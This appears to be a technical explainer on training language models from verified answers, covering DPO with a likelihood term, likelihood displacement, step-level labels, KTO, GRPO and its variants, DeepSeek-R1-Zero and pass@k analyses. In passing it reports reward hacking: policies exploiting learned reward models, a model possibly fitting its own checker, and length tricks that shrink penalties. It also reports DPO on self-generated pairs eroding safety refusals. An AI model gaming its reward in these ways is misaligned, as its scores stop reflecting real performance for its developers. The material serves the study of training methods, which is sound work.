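In each round on GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions to every problem, and a program compared the final numbers with the answer key. The team then paired correct solutions with wrong ones in list order, restarting whichever list ran out, until each problem had ten pairs. Removing overlong examples left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. The list of correct solutions also included the dataset's human-written one, so problems the model always got wrong still produced pairs. ARC has no written solutions, so the team dropped questions the model always got wrong.

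The loss for one pair adds a second term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

The new term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen solution, divided by the solution's length in tokens. Pang and colleagues settled on α = 1 and, for GSM8K, β = 0.1. The reference policy in h is the model from the previous round, so the DPO term discourages large changes within a round but doesn't tie the final model to the original one.

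At the start of training, the added term is weaker than the DPO term. The DPO term raises the log-probability of the chosen solution with a weight of β/2 = 0.05, while the added term's weight is 1/200 = 0.005 for a 200-token solution. The DPO weight shrinks as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, but the added term's weight stays constant. The two weights are equal when the gap reaches about 29.

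The table gives accuracy in percent. Plain DPO and fine-tuning had the same first-round data as the full method.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions, then plain DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the added term, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
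| DPO with the added term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

The added term raises the GSM8K score by 11 points in the first round. Fine-tuning first and then running plain DPO does not produce the same gain. The term's benefit is less clear on ARC, where plain DPO already does well, and on MATH, where the full method's first round beats simple fine-tuning by only 0.9 points.

Accuracy on GSM8K was 73.1% after the first round and 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. To test whether later rounds helped only by supplying more data, the team doubled the number of pairs in the first round. Accuracy reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. Taking the most common answer from 32 samples raised the final model's accuracy to 88.7%, compared with 70.7% for the untrained model with the same method.

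Gains shrink partly because the model makes fewer mistakes to learn from. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, even though the team made sampling more random in the last round. Labelling by final answer is also less reliable on ARC, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so some chosen solutions must have contained bad reasoning. Accuracy on ARC still rose by almost nine points.

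### The same idea on four graphics cards

Pang and colleagues trained on 64 A100 GPUs. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used far less hardware in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 questions from MATH to produce DPO-VP, short for "verifiable pairs". Over several rounds, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2%. Training took about a day on four A800 GPUs, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market. For a single GPU, the paper gives a training time of two days in one place and three in another.

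The result is close to that of SimpleRL-Zero, a reinforcement learning run for which the paper gives two averages, 48.8% and 46.9%. But the result depends heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B barely gained in the paper's experiments. Qwen models also improved under badly corrupted rewards that made a similarly sized Llama model collapse, so a large gain on Qwen alone is weak evidence for any training method. The sampled pairs can only contain solutions that the model already writes some of the time, and a model with extensive mathematical training probably writes more good ones.

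### Why a correct answer can become less probable

Lambert warns that DPO can make the chosen answer less probable. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 3. The gap between them grows by 2, and with β = 0.1 the loss improves from 0.693 to 0.598. But the chosen answer is now only 37% as probable as before, and the rejected answer 5%. If they began at 30% and 50%, they end at 11% and 2.5%. The combined probability of all other answers rises from 20% to 86.5%, even though the pair contains no information about them.

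A short calculation shows when this happens. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise each one fastest. A small DPO update moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. To a first approximation, the two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \propto \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2.$$

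The first change minus the second is ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the gap widens as intended. But the chosen answer loses probability whenever ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is larger than ‖g_w‖², because the two answers then have so much in common that pushing down the wrong one also pushes down the right one. With ‖g_w‖² = 1, ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ = 2 and ‖g_l‖² = 5, the changes are −1 and −3, as in the example.

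Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They derived a similarity score, CHES, from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors it computes at each token. If H_w and H_l are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

which has the same form as the condition above. The team trained models on groups of 512 general preference pairs with different scores. The higher the group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. Counting how many characters differ between two answers predicted nothing useful. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one, which may matter for reasoning, where a failed solution can ramble on.

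The lost probability is harmless if it moves to another correct solution, but it can also move to an answer with the opposite meaning. In one of Razin and colleagues' experiments, a small model was trained on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and much of it went to "Yes". *MaPPO* (2025) summarises a related finding called the squeezing effect, in which DPO moves probability from most answers to the one that was already most likely, excluding the rejected answer. In the divisor example, a pair that rejects the lone answer of 10 could therefore make 14 more probable, although the twelve pairs that reject 14 would work against this.

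The drop also tends to persist. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual chosen answers through four passes over the data. Of the answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in every later pass.

Pang and colleagues found that plain DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen solutions on GSM8K but raised it slightly on ARC and MATH. Yet plain DPO hurt accuracy most on MATH, where the fine-tuned model fell from 16.8% to 10.5%, so a falling likelihood can't fully explain DPO's failures on reasoning tasks.

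### Remedies and how well they work

The added likelihood term is the simplest remedy, and the GSM8K comparison is the best evidence for it. In that comparison, the term kept the chosen solutions' log-probability rising while the gap between chosen and rejected solutions still widened. However, according to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), a low weight α on the term may leave the problem in place, and a high one pulls the model far from the reference policy. Pang and colleagues tested the term only on solutions the model had recently written, and they leave open whether it's needed for solutions from other sources.

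*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that making the better answers more probable did not consistently raise a model's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that making them too probable could lower it. Those results were for general chat, where a prompt can have several good replies. For a mathematical problem, there is more reason to keep the verified solution probable, but a model that can repeat one solution word for word hasn't necessarily learned to solve the next problem.

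Another option is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own replies. For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding a likelihood term prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the added term did.

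Checked answers avoid one cause of that failure, because every pair has one right and one wrong answer. *DPO-Shift* (2025) likewise attributes much of the fall to how similar the two answers in common preference datasets are. But a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem can differ by only one arithmetic error, and none of these experiments tested CHES filtering on mathematics. Throwing away 95% of the data would also be a serious loss where correct solutions are rare.

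Other remedies change the DPO loss. MaPPO weakens the downward push on the rejected answer. SquareDPO, the method proposed in the 2026 study of persistent drops, pulls a chosen answer back towards the reference policy more strongly the further its probability has fallen. With SquareDPO, 4.21% of the answers that fell in the first pass kept falling, compared with 99.63% under DPO. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts rewards for length and adds a term that preserves probability. Plain DPO lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's average score across seven knowledge and common-sense benchmarks by 2.80 points, while the modified loss lowered it by 0.98.

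### Pairs of individual steps

A pair of whole solutions doesn't indicate where the rejected one went wrong. A wrong solution to the divisor problem may begin with the correct factorisation, 60 = 2² × 3 × 5, and make its first mistake later. DPO training then also lowers the probability of the correct steps, because they are part of the rejected solution.

A verifier for final answers can supply labels for single steps as well. The developer stops a solution after some step s, lets the model finish it K times and checks how each continuation ends. The share that succeeds is an estimate of the step's value:

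$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{continuation } k \text{ from } s \text{ reaches the correct answer}\big].$$

Suppose that after the factorisation the model sometimes writes "the exponent of 2 can be 0, 1 or 2", and seven of eight continuations from there reach the correct answer, 12. At other times it starts listing divisors in no particular order, and only two of eight succeed. The first step has an estimated value of 0.875 and the second 0.25, so they form a preference pair whose prompt is the question plus the factorisation. The probability of this shared prompt cancels in the DPO loss, so the loss compares only the two steps.

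The estimates are noisy. If two steps are equally good and each leads to a correct answer half the time, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of 0.25 with eight continuations each. A gap of 0.25 is therefore weak evidence that one step is better, while a gap of 0.625 is considerably stronger evidence. Using 32 continuations halves the error but takes four times as much computing. Even with eight, a solution with ten intermediate steps needs 80 extra continuations, whereas labelling the whole answer takes one check. Developers can avoid repeating this work for every new solution by training a process reward model on the estimates to predict step values.

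More sampling doesn't remove the method's biases. A step's value depends on the model that continues from it. A strong model may recover from a mistake, which makes the mistake look harmless, while a weak one may fail from a good position. A step that starts a wrong method, such as the faulty prime-counting rule that happens to give 12 for 60, would have a value of 1 and could score higher than a valid step from which the model sometimes fails.

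### Training on single answers

The oldest way to learn from checked answers without pairs is to fine-tune on the correct solutions and discard the rest. In the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), the model writes one solution to each problem and, if it fails, tries again to explain the answer after seeing it. The developer fine-tunes on the solutions that reach the correct answer and repeats the process. Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples several solutions per problem but does only one round. Both methods can use a problem with only correct solutions, unlike DPO, which needs a wrong one to form a pair.

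Pang and colleagues measured the weakness of this approach on GSM8K. Fine-tuning on correct solutions also raised the probability of wrong ones to almost the same level, because both share a style and most of their wording. DPO with the likelihood term made correct solutions more probable and wrong ones less so, which may explain why it reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for fine-tuning on the same data.

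In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) instead used the wrong solutions to help train a separate ranking model. They fine-tuned one model, the generator, on correct solutions only, and used DPO to train a second model to rank the generator's solutions. The ranking model learned from pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, like the 15 pairs in the divisor example. For a new problem, the generator wrote many solutions and the ranking model picked the one it gave the highest probability. The drop in likelihood matters less here because nobody samples answers from the ranking model and only the order of its scores is used.

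The team ran three rounds with 16 solutions per problem, using Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Choosing the best of 64 solutions this way improved accuracy over earlier methods of self-training and ranking by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in code. The 7-billion-parameter system beat Llama 2 70B without this training on GSM8K, but it had to write 64 solutions for each question, whereas Pang and colleagues' gains apply to a single answer.

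KTO, which needs only a good or bad mark on each answer, also learns from the wrong ones. Its loss for one answer is

$$\ell(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_{+}\big(1-\sigma(\beta\,[h(y)-z])\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct},\\ \lambda_{-}\big(1-\sigma(\beta\,[z-h(y)])\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong}. \end{cases}$$

Here h(y) is the same log-ratio as in DPO, and z is an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference policy. The loss on a correct answer decreases as h(y) rises relative to z, and the loss on a wrong answer decreases as h(y) falls relative to z. All eight solutions to the divisor problem therefore contribute to training, as would eight wrong solutions to a harder problem. A developer can use the weights λ₊ and λ₋ to correct for an imbalance, such as three correct answers and five wrong ones.

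In KTO, if z stays the same, the loss on a correct answer rises when its probability falls, and a larger fall in a wrong answer's probability can't offset that rise the way it can in DPO. Updates against wrong answers can still lower the probability of similar correct ones. Razin and colleagues did not test KTO and list it among the methods still to be studied.

### Checked pairs outside mathematics

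Many useful texts have no single correct answer but consist of claims that can be checked. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) builds training pairs from such claims. Its method, VERI-DPO, trains an 8-billion-parameter model to summarise a hospital stay from the patient's records. Another language model labels each claim in a summary as supported by the records, contradicted by them or not addressed. This checker is closer to an AI judge than to an answer matcher.

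A model could avoid contradictions by writing almost nothing, so the score for a summary also rewards content. With n_A supported, n_B contradicted and n_C unaddressed claims out of n in total, it is

$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5\,n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12) - \text{penalties for repetition and boilerplate}.$$

A summary with nine supported claims and one unaddressed claim scores 11, while one with six supported and four contradicted claims scores −3.5. Two summaries of the same records could form a pair only if their scores differed by at least 2 and their claim counts differed by no more than six. The chosen summary could contain at most two apparent contradictions, and the rejected summary had to contain at least one apparent contradiction that the checker flagged with high confidence. The team obtained 1,513 pairs from eight summaries for each of 2,160 prompts.

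Only about 29% of those confident flags were right, too few to rely on when correcting a single sentence. But the pairs compared whole summaries. On average, the rejected summary had 4.8 apparent contradictions and the chosen one had 0.5, a difference large enough to remain even if many flags were wrong.

On 20 patients kept out of training, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% when measured by the checker that had helped build the pairs, and from 11.6% to 6.4% when measured by GPT-4o, which had not. The GPT-4o measurement is fairer because the model may have learned to score well with the first checker. Two researchers in medical text generation, who did not know which system had written which summary, judged the trained model more faithful in 56 of 100 comparisons and the original more faithful in 18. On 1,000 patients from a newer dataset, the improvement measured by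 GPT-4o was much smaller, from 11.2% to 10.2%.

Control experiments showed that the gain depended on how the pairs were selected and ordered. DPO on randomly selected and randomly ordered pairs from the same prompts left the contradiction rate at about 10% under both checkers. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone hardly helped either, as the contradiction rate measured by GPT-4o fell only to 10.0%. Removing the controls on content and repetition made repetition about five times as common. The method still relied on people, because clinicians had labelled the thousands of claims used to train the claim checker.

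*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal check instead of a learned one. It trains models to translate questions about logic, law, science and everyday facts into constraints for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. To prove that a conclusion follows, the model gives Z3 the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If these cannot all be true together, the conclusion holds, provided the premises are consistent and the translation is faithful.

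A teacher model made several attempts at each question, and a filter sorted them into three groups. The best attempts had the right answer and a working formal program that represented the question properly. Others had the right answer but weak formal support, for example because the program was trivial. The rest failed in some other way. The student model first imitated the best attempts and then learned through DPO to prefer them to the other two groups. A check of the final answer alone would have accepted some of the rejected attempts.

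A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 85.6% to 97.0% accuracy across 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks. The share of problems it solved on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. Most of this improvement came from imitation, which had raised accuracy to 96.0% and the share solved on all four attempts to 89.2% before DPO began. On five harder benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues also replaced DPO with more imitation, using the same amount of compute. The share of problems solved on all four attempts was nearly identical (44.0% with imitation and 43.9% with DPO), but DPO was slightly more accurate per attempt (60.3% against 59.1%).

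Imitation helped much more here than in the hospital experiment, probably because the examples came from another model. The teacher could show the student ways of using Z3 that it rarely found by itself. The hospital model had written its chosen summaries itself, so imitating them taught it little, and the useful information was in how they differed from the rejected ones.

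## Reinforcement learning on checked outcomes

Reinforcement learning uses a verifier's scores of 1 or 0 directly, usually on answers that the current model has just written, whereas DPO needs the answers arranged in pairs first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the standard algorithm for reasoning tasks.

### From eight scores to one update

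GRPO is a policy-gradient method. Such methods sample an answer y to a prompt x and then change the model's parameters θ to make that answer more or less probable:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the answer more probable. The number A, called the advantage, sets the sign and size of the change. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes the advantage as a measure of how good an answer is relative to the average. Policy-gradient algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they keep updates from becoming too large.

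PPO estimates the average reward with a value model, a second network that predicts the reward from any point in an answer. It is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a reward. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward. As Lambert notes, developers then need to keep only the policy and the reference policy in memory, not a value model. With a verifier, they don't need a reward model either.

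In the divisor example, three of the eight answers earn 1 and five earn 0. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = +1.29, and each incorrect one has −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding (3 × 1.29 ≈ 5 × 0.77). The update raises the probability of the three solutions that end in 12 and lowers that of the other five. Without subtracting the mean reward, wrong answers would have an advantage of zero, and the update would amount to fine-tuning on the correct solutions.

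Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also makes the correct steps of a wrong solution less likely, as DPO on whole solutions does. But a step such as the factorisation of 60 probably appears in the correct solutions too, where its advantage is +1.29, so much of the error cancels out. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a process reward model scores each step.

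The last part of the algorithm limits the size of the update. Sampling is slow, so developers often make several updates with one batch of answers, and after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. GRPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

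where |y_i| is the length of an answer in tokens and "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a correct answer stops contributing once it has become 20% more probable than it was at sampling, and a token in a wrong answer stops once it has become 20% less probable. A token with a probability of 10% can thus rise to about 12% before the push ends. A token that starts at 90% never reaches its limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. If the developer makes only one update per batch, as the DeepSeekMath team did, ρ equals 1 and clipping has no effect.

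The KL term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference policy, as in ordinary RLHF. Some later versions drop it, including DAPO, a widely copied training recipe from 2025.

DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions and scored them with a learned reward model, not a verifier. Training on these scores with GRPO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. GRPO works with any source of scores, so it is not the same as RLVR.

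### Why unanimous groups contribute nothing

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so subtracting the mean leaves 0. The question then affects the update only through the KL penalty, and it would likewise yield no pairs for DPO.

Such questions are common. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed at least eight attempts to reach its first correct answer on more than 28% of the MATH training questions. Instead of taking 8 samples for every question, the paper proposes taking fewer (for instance, 4) for questions that quickly produce both right and wrong answers and more (for instance, 12) for the rest. DAPO discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and samples other questions to fill the batch.

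For mixed groups, the size of the update depends on how evenly the answers split. Suppose k of G answers are correct. Ignoring clipping and answer length, the advantages add up to

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) = s\,\big(\bar g_{+}-\bar g_{-}\big), \qquad s=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where ḡ₊ is the average gradient over the correct answers and ḡ₋ the average over the wrong ones. The multiplier s is the standard deviation of the rewards, an identity that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* uses to compare the three algorithms. It equals 0.5 for an even split, 0.48 in the divisor example, 0.33 when one answer in eight is correct and 0 when none is.

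The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so the multiplier becomes s². Under Dr. GRPO, a question with one correct answer in eight has 44% of the weight of an evenly split question, compared with 66% under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy questions, but it is still unclear whether that helps.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by answer length. The original formula penalizes each token of a wrong 2,000-token answer a tenth as much as each token of a wrong 200-token answer, so a model can reduce the penalty per token by writing longer wrong answers.

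### The link to DPO

With two samples, one right and one wrong, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The correct answer has an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1. The two updates, for GRPO and for DPO on the same pair, are

$$\text{GRPO: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big], \qquad \text{DPO: } \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big].$$

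The bracketed gradient terms are identical, so both rules move the model in the same direction. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) point to this in the subtitle of *It Takes Two*, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". In larger groups, GRPO contrasts all the correct answers with all the wrong ones. For the divisor problem, ḡ₊ − ḡ₋ equals the average gradient difference over the 15 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and GRPO multiplies this average by 0.484. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that, with rewards of 1 and 0, no clipping and updates on whole answers, the two gradients differ only in the positive weights on the pairs.

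Those weights can still make the two rules behave differently. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so the pair has less effect when the policy already separates the two answers much better than the reference policy does. GRPO's weight depends only on how many of the current samples are correct, so GRPO keeps updating the policy until the samples in a group are all correct or all incorrect, unless clipping or a KL penalty prevents it.

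DPO needs to know only which answer is better, while GRPO can use graded rewards, such as 0.5 for a program that passes half its tests. DPO also adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, while the original GRPO averages over them.

The most visible difference is that DPO in its original form trains on a fixed set of answers, while GRPO trains on fresh ones. But neither method strictly requires this. Developers can resample pairs for DPO. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao interprets group-based methods as also able to learn from answers written by an older policy, provided that something restrains the updates.

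Because the direction is the same, GRPO can in principle also make a correct answer less likely when it closely resembles a wrong one. Fresh sampling should limit this effect. If the lost probability moves to another wrong answer, the model will soon generate that answer and the verifier will mark it wrong, which can't happen with a fixed set of pairs.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models can learn from the contrast between right and wrong answers without a large group of answers to each question. They trained three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using either 16 answers per question or two. Training with two answers used an eighth of the samples and 21% of the time, and the models kept 98.1% of the average performance they reached with 16 on five benchmarks. Most differences in single-attempt accuracy were below two points, and the largest was a loss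 of 4.85 points for the 7-billion-parameter model on a set of competition problems.

Small groups are a bigger handicap on hard questions. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, two samples include both a right and a wrong answer only 9.5% of the time, while 16 samples do so 56% of the time. Wu and colleagues argue that nothing is lost if the total number of samples in the run stays the same, but in their main experiment it was eight times smaller. Over the ten passes through the data, a question with a constant 5% success rate would have had a 37% chance of never contributing to training with two samples, compared with almost no chance with 16.

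### From Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A team that included Lambert introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in its 2024 report on Tülu 3, an open family of language models. On tasks with checkable answers, the team replaced the learned reward model with a verifier. They applied RLVR after supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind GRPO, then applied the method directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model trained only to predict text. The team skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that imitating human reasoning would keep the model from finding better ways to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a January preprint, describes the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a revised account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* that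 September.

The reward had two parts, accuracy and format, both computed by fixed rules. A program checked accuracy by comparing the final answer with the key or by running the code. For the format reward, the model had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The rules placed no conditions on the content of the reasoning.

The team avoided learned reward models partly because it had found that in long training runs the policy tends to produce answers that such a model wrongly scores highly, a form of reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken more compute and complicated the process. Rule-based verifiers have faults too, as the experiments with planted errors showed, but they do not need retraining as the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to newer models, reports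 that DeepSeek did use learned preference rewards in the final stage of the later model DeepSeek-R1, once its reasoning skills were firmly established.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several samples raised it to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average human competitor's score. The model's answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" in these checks suddenly increased.

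The model received no worked examples of self-correction after its initial training, but the text it learned from contains many instances of people correcting themselves, so the behaviour is not necessarily new. Guo and colleagues conclude that base models already have substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power unlock it.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. The final DeepSeek-R1, which had further training on demonstrations and preferences, scored 83.3%. Their AIME scores were close, at 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

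### New reasoning or more reliable reasoning?

A model whose accuracy rises from 15.6% to 77.9% may have learned to solve problems that were previously out of reach, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers distinguish these cases with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 roughly measures the share of problems the model can solve at all.

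Average accuracy and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average accuracy has risen from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, code and problems with images. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than DeepSeek-V3 Base, with versions trained with RLVR. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points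 at 128 attempts.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the same base model with each of six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and the trained models' single-attempt accuracy fell 42.6 to 43.9 points short of the base model's pass@256. In a longer run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Making the trained model's sampling as random as the base model's recovered only a little of the loss.

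Guessing is unlikely to explain the results on math problems, although a model with hundreds of attempts can guess a numerical answer. The team read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the results on code, where a program has to pass every test.

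The paper's stronger claim is that all the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models. As part of the evidence, it reports that the base model also solved almost all the AIME problems that the trained model solved. The team also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found them typical of the base model's own output. But that test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, which is weak support for a general claim.

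A solution that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who wants one answer and can't check it. For that person, making rare successes reliable is an improvement, whether or not it counts as new reasoning. The loss at high k matters more where a verifier can pick out the one correct attempt, as in formal proofs and well-tested code. Xu, He and colleagues' results on CodeContests are consistent with this, since GRPO helped a great deal at one attempt but not at 512.

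Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, unlike models trained with reinforcement learning. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, called distillation, can give the student solutions that it never writes by itself, which a verifier can't do because it only scores the student's own attempts.

### Attempts to extend the range of solvable problems

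One reply is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, concluded that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model solves if developers train it for much longer and control the training carefully. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can solve, but the decline in their own longer run shows that extra steps alone are not enough.

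Another reply is that GRPO neglects rare correct answers. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied this with proofs in Lean, where lucky guesses can't pass the check. They first considered what happens if training makes every correct proof 20% more probable, the limit that clipping sets. For a theorem that the model proves half the time, accuracy at one attempt rises to 60%. For a theorem that it proves once in 512 attempts, accuracy at one attempt hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Improving results at many attempts therefore depends on making rare proofs more probable.

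GRPO often made the most likely correct proofs more probable, but almost never did so for the least likely ones. The researchers found this by ranking the sampled proofs of each theorem by their probability before training, then checking which had become more probable afterwards. Nothing in the GRPO objective favours likely answers, so they suspect that the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, causes the bias.

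Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays less for correct proofs that the model already finds easy to produce:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1-\beta_{\mathrm{rank}}\,\frac{G-\mathrm{rank}(y_i)}{G}\right).$$

R_i is 1 if the verifier accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, and the most probable proof has rank 0. With β_rank = 0.25 and 32 samples, a correct proof earns 0.75 if it is the most probable and 0.99 if it is the least probable, while a wrong proof earns nothing. The method skips groups in which every proof is correct, so the model never learns to prefer unusual proofs just because they are unusual.

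The team also found that more updates on each batch help. Likely proofs reach the clipping limit first, so later updates act only on the rarer ones. The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved in one pass, with 32 attempts per theorem.

| Training | Theorems solved | Gain over no training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,707 | – |
| GRPO | 7,860 | 153 |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 8,008 | 301 |
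| Unlikeliness reward, one update per batch | 8,023 | 316 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two updates per batch | 8,065 | 358 |

On held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward clearly improved results with many attempts but slightly lowered accuracy with one or two. All the modified versions also had a KL penalty five times stronger than plain GRPO's, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. He and colleagues report that the stronger penalty alone did not raise results with many attempts by much, but helped keep them from falling. In mathematics, however, Yue and colleagues found that adding a much weaker penalty considerably lowered pass@128. The penalty's effect therefore seems to depend on its strength and on the task.

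*F-GRPO* (2026) also changes GRPO to keep training on common correct answers from crowding out rare ones. Its gains are also often larger when the model gets many attempts. On AIME 2024, accuracy at one attempt rose from 15.0% with GRPO to 15.9%, while pass@32 rose from 29.0% to 34.6%. On Minerva, neither measure improved. These results show that GRPO loses some solutions unnecessarily, but a comparison with GRPO can't show whether the new method solves problems beyond the base model's range.

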